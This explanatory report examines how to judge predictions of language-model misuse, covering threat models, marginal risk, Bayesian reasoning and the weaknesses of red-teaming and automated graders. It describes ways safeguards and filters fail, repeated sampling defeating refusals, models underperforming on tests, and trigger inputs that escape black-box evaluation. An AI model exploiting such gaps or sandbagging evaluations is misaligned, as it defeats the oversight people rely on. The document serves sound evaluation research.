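# Evidence standards for predicting misuse of language models before harm occurs

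## What a prediction of misuse claims

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text, such as answers, letters, translations and working computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models over the internet. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download a copy and run it unobserved. Most of these models are general-purpose, and skills that are useful for office work are often useful for fraud too.

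According to *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), three decisions depend on forecasts of misuse: how widely to make a model available, how strictly to regulate it, and whether to stop developing more capable ones. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The report calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

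Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it in nearly those words and exclude accidents and incompetent use. They also concede that "harmful" is a value judgement, and keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. A malfunction is a failure of the model itself. A chatbot malfunctions when it invents a bank's telephone number, whereas a fraudster who has it write letters in the bank's name is misusing it, even if it works perfectly. The boundary is not always clear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that its own categories overlap.

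The distinction matters for prediction because a developer can roughly estimate a malfunction rate by running the model on ordinary work and counting the errors. Misuse also depends on a person who has motives, a budget and other tools, and who will change tactics when blocked. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for developers, accordingly treats misuse risk as depending on the actors and society's defences as well as the model.

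### From a warning to a checkable prediction

A year after someone warns that "this model could help scammers", nobody can tell whether they judged well. The warning is true whether ten thousand scammers use the model or none do, and "help" could mean fewer spelling mistakes or twice the income. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about the word "significantly" in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They find a forecast of a tenfold rise in damages far more useful, because a reviewer can compare it with the yearly figures and find it wrong.

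A usable prediction names a model, a malicious use, an actor, a period and a probability. Here is the scam warning rewritten, with invented details:

> There is an 80% probability that, within twelve months of Model M's public release, at least one organised fraud group will have used it to write to victims while posing as their bank, as shown by a court record or a published investigation.

This version can fail. It also exposes choices that the warning hid. An organised group has staff and money that a lone teenager lacks, so evidence about one may not carry over to the other. The clause about court records narrows the claim to documented use, which is surely less than all use, but without some such clause two people could disagree forever about whether the event had happened. (One miss would not discredit the forecaster, since an 80% forecast should miss one time in five.)

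The prediction still concerns use, not harm. A government deciding whether to restrict Model M also needs a claim about harm, perhaps in the form that Murray and colleagues propose: an X% probability of more than $Y in damage a year.

Any prediction of misuse rests on a threat model, an account of who would do what, with which model, by which steps, and to what harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the term "threat profile" for much the same thing and advises developers to write theirs before training begins. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A threat model does not itself give a probability, but it makes the scenario specific enough for someone to estimate one.

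### The chain from intent to harm

For a model to contribute to deliberate harm, several things have to happen in turn. Someone must intend the harm, choose this model over other means, get past its safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans), and gain something from it that matters to the task. They must then overcome the remaining obstacles and defences, which are often the hard part. Anderljung and Hazell, who describe a similar "Misuse Chain", give the example of a toxin design, which harms no one until somebody obtains the physical ingredients, makes the substance and distributes it. Similarly, a propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look authentic, however fluent its text.

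Written as probabilities, the chain is a product in which each term assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(harm with the model's help) = P(intends) × P(chooses the model, given intent) × P(gets past safeguards, given that choice) × P(gains, given access) × P(overcomes the rest, given the gain)

Murray and colleagues predict the harm from misuse by multiplying the number of threat actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success. They also quote a three-term version by Wisakanto and colleagues: the probability that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do.

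Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in a year intend a certain fraud. A fifth of them choose the model, half of those get past its safeguards, 30% of those gain something that matters, and 10% of those succeed in taking a victim's money. Multiplying these figures gives three successful frauds. If testers then show that everyone can get past the safeguards, the estimate rises to six. But if the final 10% was a guess and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the number of frauds could be anywhere from 0.06 to six. The test results doubled the estimate, but it is still uncertain by a factor of a hundred because the final rate is unknown.

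The word "given" in the formula also matters, because the people who get past the safeguards may not be the people who would gain from the model. In a hypothetical case, half the people who choose the model are experts, who always get past the safeguards but gain nothing because they already know what it could tell them. The other half are novices, who would gain a great deal but never get past. Half get past and half would gain, so multiplying the two suggests that a quarter do both, when in fact nobody does. Separate studies of safeguards and of usefulness could produce this mistake if they looked at different people, even if each study was sound.

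Evidence about one link in the chain from model to harm leaves the others mostly open. A high score on a chemistry test is evidence of what a poisoner might gain from a model, but not of whether any poisoner would turn to a chatbot. Criminals praising a model on a forum are evidence of intent and choice, but mail filters may still stop everything they send. If one link truly cannot hold, the whole chain fails, so a single solid negative finding could rule out the predicted harm, while no single positive finding could confirm it. Solid negatives are rare, though, because a tester who fails to get something out of a model can seldom be sure that a more persistent user would fail too.

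### The PPOu framework

Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Sastry, a researcher at OpenAI, sort the evidence about a system X and a malicious use Y by three questions, which concern plausibility, performance and observed use. They call this the PPOu framework, after the initials.

Stage 0, risk identification, is a preliminary step because somebody has to think of Y first. Researchers can ask specialists, study how people abused earlier technologies, review published lists of risks, follow policymakers' concerns, or look for weak points in a high-risk system. These methods can still miss risks. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI system that uses a synthetic voice to break into air traffic radio. If nobody thinks of that risk, nobody tests for it, and the later stages cannot correct the omission.

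The next claim is plausibility, meaning that X can do Y at least once. The usual test is red-teaming, in which people probe the model as an adversary would, though developers can also use other models to do this. Red-teaming is fairly quick and can take place before release. Testers don't have to carry out the harmful task itself. Goldstein and Sastry would accept a system's ability to design harmless new chemicals as some reason to think it could design harmful ones. They admit that how closely the tested task must resemble the harmful one is a matter of judgement, with no standard measure. A positive result doesn't establish whether any criminal would find the model worth the trouble, and a negative one may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

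At the performance stage, researchers use benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and experiments to measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply a model does a harmful task. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators to test whether someone could fake the voice of constituents. People wrote some of the letters and a language model wrote the others. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often. This is much stronger evidence than a demonstration that a model can write such a letter, because it measures how the real targets respond. But the senders were academics, and researchers can't ethically give the same tool to a professional propaganda outfit to learn what it would do. Cost models fill a little of this gap. Musser used one to estimate how a propagandist's savings depend on the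 share of usable output and the risk of discovery.

The last stage is observing whether people use X for Y, who they are, and how often they do it. Companies can monitor their own services, journalists and open-source investigators can look from outside, and databases can pool the incidents. Only this stage provides direct evidence about the first two links of the chain, intent and choice, which analysts have misjudged before. Goldstein and Sastry recount that American officials in the 1980s feared published encryption code would let the Soviets into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Evidence from observed use is still incomplete, because malicious users conceal themselves, those who get caught may differ from those who don't, and a group that ignored last year's model may take up the next.

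The framework is better for classifying evidence by stage than for making forecasts. Its three questions specify a system and a use but no time period, and no stage produces a numerical estimate. It also covers the final link in little detail, and Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that experiments at the performance stage often leave out the defences an attacker would face. Still, it guards against the common mistake of using a Stage 1 result (someone got the model to do it) to support a Stage 3 conclusion (people will do it).

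### Marginal risk and uplift

In June 2023 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that students with access to chatbots had obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and instructions for making them. The study drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so Goldstein and Sastry consider it premature to conclude anything about what the models contributed. Later studies that included such a comparison had less clear results.

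Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what the same actor could do with existing tools. It matters because withholding a model prevents only the harm that would not have happened without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-part checklist for assessing marginal risk in models with published weights. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. The researchers applied the checklist to seven misuse studies and found six incomplete. They stressed that this did not make the six wrong, but that those studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger.

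They also examined two cases. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, because image models that anyone can run on a phone made it easy for non-experts to create pictures that had long been possible with Photoshop. They found low marginal risk for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. Findings about marginal risk should carry a date because they can become less reliable over time, as the second one has. It depended on the assumption that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence, but two years later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the balance as uncertain, with criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively using AI in their operations.

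Uplift is a narrower, measurable concept related to marginal risk. It is the gain in a person's performance from having the model, compared with a stated baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a ratio, U = (performance of human with AI) ÷ (performance of human alone), where the human alone still has a search engine and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. If people alone score zero and people with the model do not, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the closest scrutiny is needed.

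Ratios can mislead because they hide the size of an increase. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but the first adds 0.4 percentage points and the second adds 40. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds should state increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Uplift also concerns only one of the steps that lead to harm. A large gain in skill adds little risk if hardly anyone wants to use it, or if the next obstacle stops everyone who does.

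An estimate of how much risk a model adds also depends on the baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. If each new model may add up to 10% to the risk from the models before it, ten releases could all pass and together raise the total risk to about 2.6 times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of comparison a "slippery slope" for models with published weights, which cannot be withdrawn. Some companies have nonetheless written it into policy. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a developer lower its own protections once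 a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. There is some logic to that, because the rival's model is already available, but every company could use the same argument in turn.

Many evaluations avoid the difficulty by having no baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues found that red-team reports rarely include one, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still describes systematic comparison as missing from most evaluations. This is partly because the comparison is hard. A court record alone could settle the prediction about Model M and the fraud group. But testing a prediction that Model M will raise fraud losses by a tenth in the coming year requires an estimate of what losses would have been if nobody had released Model M, which no one can observe.

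## How a prediction differs from a proof

Nobody can prove in advance that a fraud group will use Model M. People who argue about misuse do cite proofs, but these are often sound proofs of something else. A theorem states what follows from a set of assumptions. An existence proof shows that something can happen by demonstrating one case. A statistical inference uses the rate in a sample to estimate the rate in the larger group it came from. A forecast about human conduct gives the probability that people will do something within a stated time. These claims differ most clearly in what would refute them.

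| Claim | Invented example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | For any model that meets conditions A and B, some prompt (the text a user types in) defeats its safety training. | An error in the proof. If Model M does not meet condition A, the theorem is still true but has no bearing on Model M. |
| Existence proof | Model M has written a convincing letter in a bank's name. | Evidence that this did not happen as reported, for instance because the tester wrote the convincing part. |
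| Statistical inference | Model M complies with 2% to 5% of requests for such letters. | A larger or more representative sample with a rate outside that range. |
| Forecast | There is an 80% probability that a fraud group will use Model M within a year. | No single outcome. A long run of 80% forecasts that came true far more or less often than 80% of the time would discredit the forecaster. |

An argument can move from a proof to a prediction within a sentence. For example, someone might argue that fraudsters will use Model M because theorists have proved that safety training can fail, testers got the model to write a scam letter, and it complies with 3% of such requests. All three premises could be true and the conclusion false, because none of them concerns fraudsters, who may already have a template that works.

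### Successes and failures in testing

A single convincing letter from Model M proves that it can write one, but no number of failures proves that it can't, because the testers may have prompted it badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. They give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts.

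*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that testers need many trials only to measure average performance. To find the most a model can do, a few attempts with a person clearing obstacles may be more informative than hundreds of routine ones. A model may also do worse on a test than it could. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes conditions under which testers cannot detect this from the model's behaviour, and cites earlier work in which researchers trained models to imitate weaker models' results.

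Testers' failure to make a model do something harmful is still some evidence of safety. A developer worried about misuse needs to know only what people could get the model to do, not everything it could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers who are better at this than any likely attacker could, in principle, treat their own failure as a sign of safety. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, especially if they can retrain the model or use a version without safety training. They may not match a government's specialists, and they lose most of their advantage once the weights are public. Inferring that attackers will fail because testers did is therefore a judgement of probability, and its soundness depends on who the attackers are.

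### What the impossibility theorems prove

Developers train a model to behave well before they release it, mostly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether such training can withstand a hostile user. They treat the model as a probability distribution over text, P, and split it into an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

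P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone types anything. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, however small, and that the ill-behaved part's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence from the ill-behaved part gives, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, about which part produced it.

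Under these assumptions, for any margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt need be no longer than this number of sentences:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α enters through a logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer adds little to the guaranteed length. Training that makes the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of β between 5 and 20, so the gain would be about 0.3 to 1.4 sentences. Those values are rough, since nobody can extract the two parts from a real model and the experiments used specially trained stand-ins. The experiments also covered only mild behaviours, such as disagreeableness.

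If its assumptions hold, the theorem refutes the idea that training which makes bad behaviour rare must also make a model safe against every prompt. One assumption is that the model contains a part that stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest. Any distribution can be split into two parts mathematically, but whether a real model meets this condition is an empirical question that Wolf and colleagues leave partly to future work. *Emergence World* (2026), a study of long-running AI agents, omits the condition and describes the theorem as covering any behaviour that the model had some chance of producing before safety training. The guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence, which must be bad but need not be accurate or useful to a criminal.

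Many companies use one filter to block dangerous prompts and another to block dangerous answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on both. Its main theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart if it runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that can be set quickly but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, with no short cut. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles, but a short cut that worked on all of them would remove the theorem's premise.

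The theorem about filtering answers is stronger in one way, because it covers filters that run for longer than the model. However, Ball and colleagues construct the measure of harm along with the model, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. This measure represents harm that becomes apparent only later, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise in the text.

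Both theorems establish that filtering fails for at least one model. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a "contrived" way. The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), replies that a filter imposed by an outsider should work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good reply to anyone who promises a universal filter, but it is weaker against a company that filters only its own model and can also inspect that model's internals. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) misses this distinction, because "always" implies that filtering fails for every model.

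Ball and colleagues also argue from precedent. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw that had seemed a theoretical curiosity and took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money. So a flaw that seems contrived can be exploited in practice. Estimating how often this happens would also require counting the seemingly contrived flaws that nobody exploited.

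A related theorem concerns testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. These make up a share ε of the test questions but a larger share δ of the questions in real use. (One of the examples is a self-driving car that met little snow in testing and belongs to someone who drives in nothing else.) If L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and the rest, no method of estimating the model's risk from m randomly drawn test questions can guarantee an average error below:

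(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose that triggers are one in 10,000 test questions but half of real ones, and that L is 1, the largest possible value. After 1,000 test questions, the guaranteed error is no better than 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem also takes δ as given. For misuse, δ depends on how many people set out to ask harmful questions, which is one of the things a forecaster is trying to find out.

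These theorems don't predict when misuse will happen or who will commit it, and they would be true even if no criminal ever used a language model. The results on training and filters concern only one step between intent and harm, which is getting past the safeguards. They show that, under their assumptions, nobody can guarantee that the chance of this is zero, but it could still be one in a million or nine in ten. This matters to a forecaster who would otherwise have assumed that the chance was zero and so predicted no harm, whatever the evidence about the other steps.

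### Bayes' rule

Evidence that proves nothing can still change a probability, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The calculation starts from the base rate, which is how often misuse happens in general, before anyone considers the particular evidence. It also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears when misuse follows than when it does not. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

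odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose analysts have tracked 1,000 pairings of a new model with a malicious use, and found documented misuse within a year in 20 of them, or 2%. Criminals discussed the model on a forum before the misuse in 60% of those 20 cases, and in 10% of the other 980. That is 12 misuse cases and 98 others, so about 11% of the 110 cases with forum discussion ended in misuse. The formula gives the same answer, since odds of 2 to 98 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 6 are 12 to 98.

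The 60% is the share of misuse cases that had the sign. People often read it as the share of cases with the sign that ended in misuse, so they expect a much higher probability of misuse. That probability is lower because harmless cases are so much more common that even a tenth of them outnumber all the misuse cases. If the sign is absent, the probability of misuse falls to 8 in 890, or 0.9%.

The next table varies both inputs. In every cell, the sign appears before 60% of misuse cases. The columns differ in how often it appears when no misuse follows.

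| Base rate | Sign in 30% of other cases (ratio 2) | Sign in 10% of other cases (ratio 6) | Sign in 2% of other cases (ratio 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 10.9% | 38% |
| 20% | 33% | 60% | 88% |

A sign that raises a base rate of 20% to 60% would raise a base rate of 0.1% to less than 1%. Two people can therefore agree about a piece of evidence but disagree about the forecast because they started from different base rates. Further signs multiply the odds again if they are independent. A second sign as strong as the forum chatter, from a separate source, would raise the 11% to 42%, but ten news articles about the same forum would leave it at 11%.

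In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies Bayes' rule to red-teaming to judge whether a model's risk is elevated or acceptable. Suppose an elevated-risk model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable-risk model does so for one in 2,000. Finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of elevated risk by only 0.77, and finding exactly one multiplies them by 1.54, so neither result should change many people's minds about the model's risk.

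Kaur also explains why a high success rate for an attack can be worthless as evidence. If a red-teaming method succeeds against 90% of risky models and 90% of acceptable ones, testers can't use its result to tell which kind of model they have. If it succeeds against 90% of risky models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is risky to a ninth of what they were. To know which situation they are in, testers need to try the method on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their methods succeed on them.

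The forum figures above are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. After a case of misuse, investigators look back for signs that people missed, but hardly anyone looks for the same signs where nothing happened, so the 10% is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the answer would range from about 20% down to 4%, and an honest forecaster would give that range. The base rate is also uncertain because it depends on which past cases count as comparable.

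### Calibration

A single case can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If an analyst gives misuse an 11% chance and it follows, that no more discredits the analyst than one miss discredits an 80% forecast. A single case also does little to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose a colleague had put the chance at 20%. If misuse follows, that outcome was 1.8 times as likely under the colleague's forecast as under the analyst's. If it doesn't, that outcome was 1.1 times as likely under the analyst's forecast as under the colleague's.

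The better test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens over many forecasts. If an analyst puts the chance of misuse at 11% in each of 200 cases, misuse should follow in about 22 of them. Chance alone would usually keep the count between 13 and 31, so a count of 60 would show that the forecasts were far too low. Twenty cases would be too few, because even if 11% were right, there would be about a one in ten chance of no misuse in any of them. These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If all 20 forecasts concerned the same model, its developer could prevent misuse in every case by withdrawing it.

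A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be very useful. In the example of 1,000 cases, an analyst who says 2% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 10.9% when the sign appears and 0.9% when it doesn't, but only the second analyst can say which cases to watch.

Forecasts of catastrophes are harder to check, since nobody could collect 200 outcomes. A forecaster's good record on fraud is some evidence of judgement, but it may not carry over to weapons, where the base rate is much lower and much less certain. Forecasts can also change what happens. If a warning leads a company to add safeguards and no misuse follows, the warning may still have been right. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating a condition, such as "if the company releases Model M without further safeguards".

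### Two opposite errors

Nobody can prove what people will do next year, so demanding proof means in practice treating every probability as zero until the harm occurs. A prediction can be more than speculation without being proven, as weather forecasts and insurance premiums are. It differs from a guess when the forecaster gives a base rate, a reason to think the evidence is more common when misuse follows, and a number that can be tested against later records. Many warnings offer none of these and can fairly be called speculation. Misuse will usually not follow a forecast of 11%, but that probability is still more than five times the base rate. Whether it is high enough to justify a restriction depends on how much harm the restriction would prevent and how much it would cause.

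The opposite error is to treat a demonstration as a forecast. Suppose skilled testers can get at least one harmful output from every model that people later misuse, and from 90% of the models that people don't misuse. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so a successful demonstration raises the probability of misuse from a base rate of 2% to just 2.2%. A demonstration would be much more informative if testers seldom succeeded with models that people don't misuse.

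Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, found a similar gap in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked non-experts to plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By one measure, the plans written with a model's help included expert-level instructions across these domains. But when the researchers compared those plans with those of people who had only public tools, they confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological domain. The participants were volunteers playing a part, so even that result concerns what a model adds for someone who has already decided to use it.

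## Red-team findings and what they show

Suppose the developer of Model M asks a red team to find out, before release, whether fraudsters could use it to write letters in a bank's name. Two teams could both truthfully say that they had red-teamed the model for fraud, even if their exercises had almost nothing in common. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. They found that the instructions and set-up varied in thirteen ways. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks, and the testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals.

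### Harms, testers and access

A red team is unlikely to find a harm that it didn't choose to look for. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of red-team prompts, and concluded that practitioners tend to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. Most existing collections are in English. A team that sends Model M single requests in English could therefore miss a failure that appears only in a long conversation or in another language.

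A red team can also test for outputs that aren't harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 "harmful" prompts that other researchers had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues judged that answering only one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The researchers who wrote the prompts had reported success rates above 80% for that category on two OpenAI models and presented this as a failure of OpenAI's prohibition.

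Red-team findings also depend on who is recruited to do the testing. Fraud investigators know which letters deceive people, and language model specialists know how to get around a model's refusals to write them, but few people know both. If amateur testers fail, that is some evidence that amateur fraudsters would fail too, but very little evidence that organised groups would.

What red-team testers can learn depends on their access to the model. Testers who use the public version are testing the model's ability and its safeguards together, so if they fail, they may not know which of the two stopped them. Testers who use a version without safeguards learn more about ability, but their success doesn't show that a customer could do the same. Goldstein and Sastry describe an even stronger test, in which the red team trains the model to do the harmful task. If the model still can't do the task,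 it is unlikely to be able to do it without that training.

### The wording of the instructions

Feffer and colleagues also experimented with red-team instructions. They had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises, run by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each rewritten version named physical harm, psychological harm or harm to a person's autonomy, at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 sets. The same language model then wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, refined them automatically and tried them on five target models with published weights. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

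| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Names a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

Most of these differences are small, but averaging obscures some larger ones. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the broad category and 5.3% when they named a specific, notorious danger. Feffer and colleagues attribute this gap to the explicit request triggering refusals that the vaguer one did not. A team that named only the notorious danger might therefore have reported that the model was fairly safe.

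A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied or divided the estimated odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model did so by about 1.31. The main patterns held when a leading proprietary model served as the attacker and, separately, when it served as the target.

The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about the kind of harm. Feffer and colleagues assigned the harms themselves, but the examples and definitions came from the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The study also had no human testers. An automated attacker may follow a narrow brief more literally than a person, who might stray from it and find something.

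### Attempts and grading

The success rate of an attack can depend more on the number of attempts than on the method. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which a new attack method succeeded 89% of the time on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, compared with 31% for an older method, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had only one. A request that has a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

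To test whether repetition alone would work, Chouldechova and colleagues sent another Llama 2 model the 160 prompts described above, undisguised, 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers more varied. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. A red team should therefore get about as many tries as an attacker would. A fraudster may be able to keep trying for hours unless the company notices and closes the account.

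A person or a program then has to decide which answers count as successes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to grading software. To see whether this affects results, the researchers ran two attacks on two Llama models and gave the resulting 2,080 answers to each of eight automated graders from the papers. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 answers to the first attack by hand.

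By hand, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, which is no real difference. The automated graders gave figures from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them ranked the models in opposite orders:

| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the gap in the OpenAI row remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of them failures, but they split on 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had labelled as successes.

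Some of this disagreement comes from error and some from different definitions of harm. One grader checked only for phrases of refusal, so it would count as a success a letter from Model M that no bank customer could believe. A grader that checked whether the letter could plausibly deceive anyone would reject it. The success rate also depends on the cut-off. With one grader that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted. The hand labels reflect one person's judgement and knowledge, so they are not a final standard.

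A grader can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the reported rate as follows:

reported rate = (share of true successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true rate))

Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each of two models. The grader catches 76% of the successes on the first model and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so it reports a 46% success rate. It catches 90% of the successes on the second and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so it reports 60%. The second model therefore looks much less safe, even though the grader is right 80% of the time on both.

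If a red-team report shows only a model's most harmful output, readers can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the worst of 400. The tested version may also be out of date, and papers often omit the details that would reveal this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic evaluations of language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the papers available in full, only 18.4% gave the date of testing. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Red-teamers sometimes have good reason to withhold their instructions, which could help an attacker, but they could still report how long the instructions were, what they covered and how they defined harm.

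### When testers find nothing

If the red team can't get a convincing letter out of Model M, the model may still be able to write one, and the testers' methods may have failed to bring it out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance, which hardly anyone would have predicted.

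Bayes' rule shows how much the testers' skill matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Model M has some dangerous ability. If the testers would find the ability 90% of the time when it is present, finding nothing reduces that chance to 2.4%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to 17%. Without the reference models that Kaur describes, a red team can't tell which detection rate applies.

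Testers can also miss a capability by stopping too soon. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* described tests in which researchers varied how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a model could use on a task. One task was a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a team that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure every time. About 8% of AISI's narrower hacking exercises also needed 10 million or more. Extra tokens did not help on every test, and on a medical one every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

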